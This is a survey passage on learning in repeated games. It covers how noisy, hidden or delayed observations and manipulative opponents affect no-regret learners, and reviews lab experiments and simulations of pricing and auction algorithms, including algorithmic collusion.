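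Chapman and colleagues use a Bayesian filter to estimate the other players' true actions from the observations and the error rate. In many potential games, fictitious play with this filter reaches a pure equilibrium, while ordinary fictitious play fails to. In a simulated box-pushing task, a method built on the filter earned on average twice as much as the best existing method.

Misreadings cause a different problem for informed learners, who don't know the payoff matrix, because they record some payoffs under the wrong action. The records for rare actions are distorted most. In the game with the hidden bad row, that row always lost in column 2, which came up once in a thousand rounds. If the learner misreads 1% of columns, about 91% of the rounds it records as column 2 are really column 1, where either row wins half the time. The bad row therefore appears to lose only about 55% of the time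 in column 2. A learner that waits for 20 straight losses in column 2 before switching will almost never switch, and can lose about 1,000 over a million rounds, as much as if it had never observed the columns.

The fast rules for zero-sum games with observed actions also rely on a correct shared record, because both players use it to work out each other's strategies. Under Hait and colleagues' rule, a misreading directly affects only the next epoch, after which the players make new estimates. Under Zhang's rule, both players must give each round the same weight, and each updates its private strategy from the previous one, so a single misreading could leave them out of step for much longer. Neither rule's guarantee covers such errors.

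Rules that use others' actions as a signal are especially fragile when players misread those actions. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule, players stay at a pure equilibrium only while each of them sees that everyone has repeated their actions. In the three-by-three game whose equilibrium took about a hundred rounds to find, if two players use this rule and each misreads one action in a hundred, they stay at the equilibrium for only about 50 rounds on average before one of them starts searching again.

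### Hidden and delayed actions

Missing observations matter little if they are missing at random, since the learner can leave those rounds out. They can do more harm if what the learner sees depends on what the rival did. Suppose a rival in matching pennies shows heads in 60% of rounds but hides half of those rounds from the learner. Heads then make up only 43% of the rounds the learner sees. A learner who wants to match and uses fictitious play therefore shows tails and loses 0.2 per round on average, while one who uses Exp3 learns from its payoffs to show heads and wins almost 0.2.

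A short delay does little harm to ordinary fictitious play. After 1,000 rounds, leaving out the ten most recent rounds changes each recorded frequency by at most one percentage point. Delays do more harm to rules that depend on the latest action, such as optimistic fictitious play, which counts it twice.

When payoffs are hidden, a player who relies on them alone can learn nothing, but one who sees the opponent's actions can still do about as well as the opponent in symmetric zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) credits this result to Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) and extends it to games with changing states. The learner copies the opponent's past actions. Its payoff from playing rock against paper is the opposite of its payoff from playing paper against rock, so the two cancel if they occur equally often.

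### Players who come and go

A player who sees one rival may not see all of them. Suppose a firm watches a competitor's prices and keeps an average of its own payoff for every pair of prices. After 1,000 visits to one pair, the average is 0.8. A second competitor then enters the market without the firm noticing, and the true average for that pair falls to 0.3. After another 100 visits, the firm's estimate is still about 0.75, and a UCB rule would treat it as nearly certain because it is based on so many visits.

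Exp3's regret bound still holds when players arrive or leave. But the bound compares Exp3 with the best fixed action over the whole history, which may be a poor standard after an arrival. If action A yields 0.1 more per round than B for 5,000 rounds, and a newcomer then makes B better by the same amount, B's total payoff takes another 5,000 rounds to catch up.

Restarting the rule solves this problem, and a learner who sees the newcomer knows when to restart. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, a learner who sees only payoffs needs about 100 rounds after the change before a shift of 0.1 in the average payoff reaches two standard errors.

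Some rules also require players to know how many players there are. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) gives a fast rule for games with n players and m actions each, in which no learning rate may exceed 1/(256·n·√m). A player who doesn't know about some of the others may set this limit too high for the guarantee to hold.

### What a manipulator can gain

The long memory that makes a learner slow to notice a newcomer also lets opponents exploit the learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs, an opponent who knows the game, called the optimizer, can earn nearly its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low external regret. The optimizer plays close to its Stackelberg strategy in every round, and the learner must eventually best-respond or its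 regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Against many common rules, the optimizer can earn even more by changing its strategy partway through. Deng and colleagues used the following game, but instead of 0.1 they used a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer. The optimizer's payoff is listed first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
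| Optimizer plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if it plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, so the optimizer's Stackelberg value is only 0.

Suppose the optimizer and the learner play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hedge behaves almost the same way once the differences between totals are large. The optimizer plays top for the first 5,000 rounds and bottom for the rest. The next table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

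| | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 rounds of top | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | left |
| After 500 rounds of bottom | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | right |
| After 5,000 rounds of bottom | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | game over |

The optimizer earns nothing for 5,500 rounds and then 2 per round for the remaining 4,500, a total of 9,000. As the small number in the game shrinks, the optimizer's average approaches 1 per round.

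The learner gains 500 from left in the first half, then loses it before giving left up, ending with 0. No fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. Yet it chooses right for the last 4,500 rounds, when middle would have earned 1 each time. It avoids middle because of the losses middle would have made in the first half. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) likewise attribute such poor responses to the memory built into these learning rules.

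Deng and colleagues showed that the optimizer can't do better than its Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero, in any of the following cases:

- The game is zero-sum, or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has low swap regret.

Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained by picking a replacement for each of its actions and playing it every time it had played the original. In the example it is at least 4,500, because replacing right with middle would have gained that much. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports that earlier work has also shown that low swap regret is necessary to stop optimizers from gaining in this way.

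Low swap regret doesn't prevent strategic teaching, however. In Schipper's game, the column player has only two actions and best-responds to what the row player does, but its payoff still falls from 13 at equilibrium to 7. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learner manipulable only if some opponent can earn more than its own Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't vanish. By that definition, Schipper's column player isn't manipulable, despite its lower payoff.

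A stronger regret guarantee can lower a player's payoff. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret never does worse, and sometimes does better, by controlling only its external regret instead of its swap regret. They also showed that in almost every game without a pure equilibrium, if both players keep their swap regret low, at least one could do much better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

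### Whether payoff-only learners are safer

An opponent can steer a learner who doesn't see its actions, because those actions determine the learner's payoffs. In Schipper's game, a payoff-only column player finds that left earns 7 and right earns 6 while the row player plays down, so it learns left too. Schipper's argument covers both payoff-only rules and rules that use observed actions. Deng and colleagues' manipulation works against Exp3 as well as Hedge, since Exp3's estimates are noisy versions of the totals Hedge uses. Their bound for learners with low swap regret also applies to both kinds of feedback.

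Slow learning offers some protection against manipulation in short games. Suppose Schipper's column player uses fictitious play and has seen up for 100 rounds. The row player must then play down for about another 100 rounds before the column player switches to left. During those rounds the row player earns 9 per round instead of 13, a total loss of 400. After the switch it earns 2 more per round than the original 13, so it needs 200 more rounds to break even. A payoff-only learner who seldom tried left may take longer to teach, which increases the row player's loss. But such a learner also responds slowly to opponents who aren't trying to manipulate it.

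In zero-sum games, low external regret limits the manipulator's gains but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a goalkeeper uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.02 to choose which way to dive, and a kicker alternates between left and right. On the first kick of each pair, the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way. On the second, the goalkeeper is slightly more likely to dive towards the side of the last kick, so the kicker scores with a probability of 0.505. Over 10,000 kicks, the kicker scores about 25 more goals than the 5,000 expected against a goalkeeper who is always equally likely to dive either way.

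Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that noise in a learner's records often doesn't prevent this. Even if the records contain random errors and the learning rate falls like 1/√t, an opponent who knows the learning rule can still gain order √T over T rounds under fairly broad conditions, without seeing the errors. The theorem assumes that the learner has a noisy total for every action, so it doesn't directly cover Exp3, whose errors depend on its own choices. Still, it is a reason not to count on noisy feedback for protection.

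Manipulating a learner can also be computationally hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied games that aren't zero-sum, with a manipulator who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's rule. They proved that no efficient method can always find a plan that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one, unless P = NP, meaning that a huge class of problems thought to be intractable can be solved efficiently. The theorem covers Hedge and several related rules, but it concerns the worst case in large games and measures plans against the best possible one. Manipulation can be much simpler in a small game, such as the three-action game, where the optimizer only needed to change its action once.

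### Rules with a fallback

Some learning rules benefit from cooperative opponents while protecting against hostile ones. Ordinary optimistic rules are no longer guaranteed to converge quickly when players deviate. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) notes that players may deviate because of outside constraints or for strategic reasons.

In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues gave a rule for zero-sum games that switches to a safer method if the opponent deviates from the rule. Its regret is constant when both players use it and of order √T against any opponent. But even a small early deviation can trigger the switch, after which the player has only the √T guarantee.

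Tsuchiya and colleagues replaced this switch with a learning rate that adjusts gradually. Apart from factors that depend on the number of actions, the learning rate in each round is of order

1 ÷ √(1 + sum of squared changes in the observed payoffs so far).

If both players follow the rule, their strategies soon stop changing much, so the sum stays bounded and the learning rate stays high. If the opponent behaves erratically, the sum grows and the learning rate falls, at worst as it does in ordinary Hedge.

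If the opponent's total deviation from the rule is C, the player's regret over T rounds is of order √C, ignoring logarithms, and never more than order √T. If the opponent abandons the rule in 100 of a million rounds, this adds regret of order 10, well below the limit of order 1,000. A player's own deviations can add regret in proportion to their size, which gives both players a reason to follow the rule.

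Wrong observations do more harm than an opponent's deviations. If a player sees false payoffs but receives the true ones, its regret can grow in proportion to the total error. If it also receives the altered payoffs, for example because the game itself has changed, the added regret is only of order √C. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) also analyses its rule for zero-sum games under opponent deviations and false payoffs. In both papers, the players see the expected payoff of every action, so the results don't cover informed learners who misread an opponent's action.

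Brown and colleagues use a fallback for a different purpose, to bring players to an equilibrium they chose in advance. Both players follow a fixed schedule of actions whose frequencies approach that equilibrium, and each compares its regret with the amount expected under the schedule. If the opponent breaks the schedule too often, the player switches to an ordinary low-regret rule. It tolerates few violations relative to the length of the game, so its regret stays low against any opponent. However, the players must know the game to calculate the schedule, and a player that has switched never returns to the schedule, even if the opponent does.

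## Experiments with people and with pricing algorithms

The theorems so far concern players who follow a prescribed rule, but people in laboratory experiments make up their own. Information about rivals has often changed the actions they settle on, but it hasn't reliably made them learn faster. Many firms now use learning algorithms to set prices and bids. Pricing algorithms learn much faster when they use information about rivals to calculate what other prices would have earned, and they also settle on different prices.

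### Matching pennies with and without the opponent's record

Mookherjee and Sopher had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies. Subjects who saw nothing of their opponent's record let their past experience with heads and tails influence their next choice. Subjects who saw their opponent's past choices and payoffs came considerably closer to choosing independently from round to round, as they would in equilibrium. They also had more reason to choose independently, because their opponents could see any pattern in their choices. The information therefore changed how people played, but the comparison doesn't measure how quickly they learned to play that way.

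*Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997) reports a later experiment using games with four or six actions per player. Play differed substantially from equilibrium and was best explained by a rule in which players favour actions according to their average payoffs so far.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Observation had a larger effect in markets where firms choose how much to produce. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), 120 subjects acted as firms in such markets, in groups of four, for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to make. In each round, each subject had a two-thirds chance of being able to change their quantity.

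Three outcomes serve as benchmarks. The firms' joint profit is highest when they produce 49.5 units in total, which gives a price of 50.5. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2 and a price of 20.8. In the competitive outcome, each firm produces 24.75, for a total of 99, and the price equals the cost, so no firm makes a profit.

All subjects saw their own profit after each round. The table shows what else they knew and how much each group of four produced on average.

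| Knowledge of the market | Information about the other firms | Total quantity, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Their total quantity | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each firm's quantity and profit | 91.6 |
| A few general facts | Each firm's quantity and profit | 96.4 |
| None | None | 93.6 |
| None | Each firm's quantity and profit | 138.9 |

In the last two rows, nobody knew the demand or the costs, so the difference comes from seeing the other firms. Seeing them took subjects further from equilibrium. Those who saw their rivals produced so much that the price usually fell to zero, and they made losses in almost every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that these subjects didn't understand the situation, so they ran the treatment in the middle row, where they told subjects that all firms were alike, that conditions would stay the same and that the price would fall as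 total quantity rose. If we leave out one group that behaved very oddly, production in that treatment was close to the competitive level of 99.

Subjects who knew the demand and costs could work out their best response, and the software had a button for it. Yet they too produced significantly more when they saw each rival's quantity and profit. Seeing this information changed the level at which production settled, not how fast it settled. With or without this information, their average production over the last 20 rounds was almost the same as over the last 35. Subjects who saw only their own profit were still adjusting, and their average production was 102.1 over the last 35 rounds and 93.6 over the last 20.

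Imitation explains the extra production. Suppose all four firms are at the Nash equilibrium, where each earns 392, and one of them raises its quantity from 19.8 to 24.75. The price falls to 15.85. The firm that expanded now earns 368, less than before, but the other three earn only 294. If the firm compares its own profits over time, it will see that expanding was a mistake, but competitors that imitate the most profitable firm will expand too. Once all four produce 24.75, they earn nothing.

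The same thing happens at any price above cost. All firms earn the same amount per unit, so the largest producer has the highest profit and the others copy it. Huck and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Fernando Vega-Redondo, which shows that firms that copy the most profitable firm, and very rarely make mistakes, spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome in the long run.

People only partly followed this rule. Among the 24 subjects who knew the market and saw each rival's results, 16 tended to move towards their best response and six towards the quantity of the most profitable firm. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) again found more competition when firms saw their rivals' individual actions and profits instead of averages.

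In all these experiments, the subjects who saw individual actions also saw individual profits. Seeing actions alone might have had a weaker effect, although a subject who knew that all firms had the same costs could have calculated rivals' profits from their quantities.

### Twelve hundred rounds

Competition authorities usually worry about the opposite effect, that firms will find it easier to keep prices high if they can watch each other. This does happen if people play for long enough. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) shortened each round to four seconds, which let 72 subjects play 1,200 rounds in under two hours. Half played in pairs and half in groups of three, with new partners after every 400 rounds. The subjects knew that all players had the same payoff function but not what it was, and after each round they saw everyone's quantity and profit.

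| | Two firms: quantity each | Two firms: profit each | Three firms: quantity each | Three firms: profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 (median) | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Rounds 1–400 (median) | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Rounds 401–800 (median) | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 (median) | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| Competitive outcome | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
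| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

In the first 50 rounds, about as long as most earlier experiments, production rose towards the competitive level. It then fell past the Nash quantity without levelling off, and by the end the pairs were earning almost as much as a perfect cartel. Stopping the experiment after 50 rounds would have led to the wrong conclusion about where play settles.

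Friedman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to how subjects adjusted their quantities. In the first 50 rounds, a subject in a pair moved about 60% of the way up to a rival who produced more, but hardly moved down towards one who produced less. In the last 50 rounds, subjects moved at least a third of the way towards the rival's quantity, whether the rival produced more or less. This makes collusion stable, because if one firm expands, the other soon follows and both earn less. If the first firm then cuts back, the other follows again. Subjects could do this without knowing their best responses, and a paid quiz after the experiment showed that most never learned them.

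Everyone in this experiment saw their rivals' actions, so it can't show whether players who saw only their own payoffs would also have colluded. In theory they might. Huck and colleagues simulated four firms that each kept changing their quantity in the same direction while their profit rose and reversed direction when it didn't, apart from a few random steps. The firms averaged about 14.35 units each, much closer to the cartel quantity of 12.375 than to the Nash quantity of 19.8. When all the firms happen to cut production together, each one's profit rises, so each keeps cutting as if its own cut had caused the increase. The human subjects who saw only their own profits showed no sign of moving toward the cartel quantity in 40 rounds.

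### Contributing to a black box

Public-goods games have a simpler equilibrium. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) studied a version in which each of four players has 40 coins and decides how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 or 6.4 and divide it equally among the players, so a player gets back 0.4 or 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. Whatever the others do, a player earns the most by contributing nothing at the low rate and everything at the high rate.

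The 236 subjects made 80 decisions each, in four runs of 20 rounds, with random new partners every round. In the black-box runs, they knew only that a box would take their coins and return some number of coins according to a fixed formula with a random component. Nobody told them that other people were involved. In the other runs, they knew the rules and saw their partners' contributions, and some also saw their partners' payoffs.

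At the low rate, contributions fell towards zero similarly with and without this information. At the high rate, the treatments differed more, and learning was slow, especially in the black box. Some subjects learned to contribute everything, while others never did, even when they knew the rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2013), reported about the same rate of convergence with and without information, but the 2016 results support this only at the low rate.

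Nax and colleagues suggest that variable payoffs may have slowed learning at the high rate. The size of the payoffs supports this. For each coin contributed, a player loses 0.6 coins at the low rate and gains 0.6 at the high rate, so the incentive is equally strong. But a 20-coin change in the partners' total contribution changes the player's payoff by 8 coins at the low rate and 32 at the high rate. Going from no contribution to a full one changes the player's payoff by only 24 coins at either rate, so in the high-rate black box, changes in the partners' contributions can easily hide the effect of the player's own choice.

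The subjects' habits also help explain why information made so little difference at the low rate. In the black box, after a steady or rising payoff, subjects repeated their contribution 33% of the time and otherwise changed it by an average of 9.2 coins. After a fall, they repeated it 23% of the time and otherwise changed it by an average of 11.4 coins. Young's trial-and-error rule is similar: calm players experiment occasionally and discontent ones search widely. Subjects who knew the rules and saw the others' contributions searched in much the same way, so some people apparently keep learning from their own payoffs even when they could do better.

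The black-box experiment varied both what subjects knew about the rules and what they saw. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) explained the rules to all 616 participants and varied only what they saw after each round. Participants stayed in the same groups of four for all nine rounds. The rate was 1.6, so each participant earned the most by contributing nothing.

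| Shown after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Partners' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Participants who saw their own payoffs learned faster, and seeing their partners' contributions as well made no significant difference. Everyone knew the rules, so they could have calculated their payoffs from the contributions alone, but they evidently made little use of this. Only a quarter correctly answered afterwards that the most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. Before the main game, 82% had contributed something when their partners were computers that chose at random, even though contributing then benefited nobody.

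Some economists instead attribute the usual fall in contributions to fair-minded people who stop giving when others don't give. If that were the main cause, seeing partners' contributions should have sped up the fall. Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations across 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, and also favoured learning from payoffs. However, seeing others' actions can't help much in these games, because a player's best action is the same whatever the others do. In a game such as matching pennies, a player has to know or guess the rival's action to choose well.

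### Two uses of a rival's price

A pricing algorithm can use a rival's price in two ways, with opposite effects. It can choose its next price in response, which lets it punish a rival for undercutting. It can also calculate what its other prices would have earned against the rival's price, which shows how profitable undercutting would be.

As an example of punishment, suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them 2 per unit, and customers buy one unit per round from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10. If both firms charge 10, they share the sales and earn 4 each per round. A firm that cuts its price to 9.90 earns 7.90 in that round. But suppose its rival then cuts its price almost to cost, and both earn about 0.07 per round from then on. If a firm values profit 5% less for each round of delay, continuing to charge 10 is worth 80 and undercutting is worth about 9.

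In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with differentiated products and made this kind of response possible by letting Q-learning algorithms base their prices on past prices. The algorithms kept prices above the competitive level. Each algorithm updated only the value of the price it had charged, so it didn't calculate what other prices would have earned.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares the two uses in the market just described, with about 100 possible prices. Its basic algorithm gives no weight to future profits and has no memory of past prices, so it can't punish rivals. It keeps an estimate of what each price earns and always charges the price with the highest estimate. All estimates start above the highest possible profit, so the algorithm tries many prices before it settles on one.

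One version of the pricing algorithm uses its own profit to update its estimate for only the price it charged. Another has full feedback because it receives the rival's price and the demand function, and it updates its estimates for every price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, added a third version, which doesn't receive the rival's price but uses its own sales and the rule that a higher price never increases sales. The table also includes results for algorithms that gave weight to future profits and stored both firms' last prices. In each case, both firms used the same version.

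| What the algorithm learns from | Median price, no memory or future | Rounds to settle | Median price, with memory and future | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 8.39 | 4,550 | 10.00 | about 4,000,000 |
| Own profit and sales, falling demand | 2.13 | under 500 | 7.50 | – |
| Own profit, rival's price, full demand | 2.13 | 115 | 6.25 | about 750,000 |

The Nash equilibrium price in the simple game is 2.03 or 2.13, just above cost. Algorithms with full feedback reached this price, while those without it took about 40 times as long to settle and ended up with prices far above the equilibrium.

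Two payoff-only algorithms can get stuck charging 8.89 and earning about 3.45 each, even though either could earn 6.79 by charging 8.79. An algorithm usually tries 8.79 early on, when its rival may well be charging less. If so, it sells nothing and lowers its estimate of what 8.79 earns. The rival's price later rises, but the estimate stays low because the algorithm updates only the estimate for the price it charges. Once both algorithms earn more at 8.89 than their estimates for any other price, they never try another.

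Random experimentation lowered prices less than adding competitors did. Asker and colleagues tested algorithms that learned only from their own payoffs and experimented with random prices for 10,000 rounds before settling. Even when 40% of prices were still random at the end of that period, the median final price was 4.15. The median fell to 2.84 with three firms and 2.13 with four, although the algorithms took about 10,000 rounds to settle.

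In the third version, the algorithm avoids most of this problem without seeing the rival's price. If it charges 6 and sells nothing, it would also have sold nothing at 7, 8 or 9, so it can lower its estimates for all these prices at once. In the simple game, this alone lowers the median price to 2.13. The gap between payoff-only learning and full feedback therefore came largely from knowledge about the market, and closing only part of it required seeing the rival's price.

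The patient algorithms settle so slowly that a firm could hardly let them learn while doing business. If they set one price every 30 seconds, a million rounds take about a year. Firms would more likely train them in simulations first, but rivals in the market may behave differently from the simulated ones.

### Revealing the bid needed to win

Auctions give a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning algorithms bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the losing bid, the algorithms learned to bid close to 1, as in equilibrium. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the equilibrium bid is just below 1, but the average bid was 0.24.

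Banchio and Skrzypacz then told both bidders after each first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won. This let a bidder work out what every possible bid would have earned, and bids rose to highly competitive levels. Google had started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

Suppose both algorithms bid 0.3, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.4, it earns 0.6 and the other earns nothing until it also bids 0.4, after which each earns 0.3 on average. An algorithm that updates only the estimate for its current bid still has an estimate of about 0.35 for bidding 0.3, so it soon tries 0.3 again, and both may end up back at that bid. An algorithm that receives the winning bid can calculate that 0.3 would have lost every auction against 0.4, so its estimate for 0.3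 falls to zero and it doesn't return to that bid.

The revealed bid makes the algorithms more short-sighted in one respect, because the calculation ignores the chance that the rival will also return to 0.3. This costs the bidders money and benefits the seller. But the result may depend on the learning rule. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the low revenue in first-price auctions as specific to certain implementations of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same algorithm.

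Agents based on large language models can read the rules of an auction and reason about them, so they may not need thousands of rounds to learn that a slightly higher bid wins. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) places two such agents in a first-price auction like Banchio and Skrzypacz's, with an item worth 1, 3.2 or 10 to both. After each auction, both agents learn whether they won and the lowest bid that would have won. The design has no comparison group of agents who learn only whether they won, so it can't isolate the effect of the additional information.

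### Collusion or incomplete learning

Economists disagree about whether algorithms that keep prices high are colluding or have not learned that they could earn more by undercutting. Banchio and Skrzypacz read the results of Calvano and colleagues as evidence that algorithms with a record of past prices adopt strategies typical of implicit cartels. But similar prices can arise when algorithms cannot use such strategies.

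Asker and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding memory, and then weight on future profits, to payoff-only algorithms. They used a coarser set of 25 prices, for which the highest Nash price is 2.51. When the algorithms had no memory and ignored future profits, the median price was 8.34. Letting them condition on both firms' last prices raised it only to 8.75. When they also valued future profits, it rose to 10, the monopoly price. More than four fifths of the increase above the Nash price was therefore present before future punishment could affect the algorithms' choices.

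Incomplete learning about current profits doesn't fully explain the high prices, however. Patient algorithms with full feedback can calculate exactly what undercutting would earn in the current round, and their median price was still 6.25. But they can't calculate how their rival would have responded to a price they didn't charge. If their initial estimates of profits in later rounds happen to be low, they avoid undercutting as if their rival would punish it. When they experimented more, the median fell to 4.59, so part of this apparent collusion came from estimates they hadn't tested.

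More experimentation doesn't always solve the problem. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders kept bidding low even when they never stopped experimenting, though they kept no record that would have let them punish each other. A bidder that keeps trying other bids still misjudges them if it values each one by what it earned when the rival was bidding differently.

The explanation matters to a regulator or auctioneer deciding whether to hide rivals' prices, because hiding them makes it harder for algorithms to punish each other but also removes information that can show them how much they would gain by undercutting. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, algorithms that never saw a rival's price and learned only from their own profits charged a median of 8.34, compared with 6.25 for patient algorithms that used rivals' prices for both purposes. The first group also ignored future profits, so the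 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding prices, but it shows that algorithms can keep prices high without seeing each other's prices.
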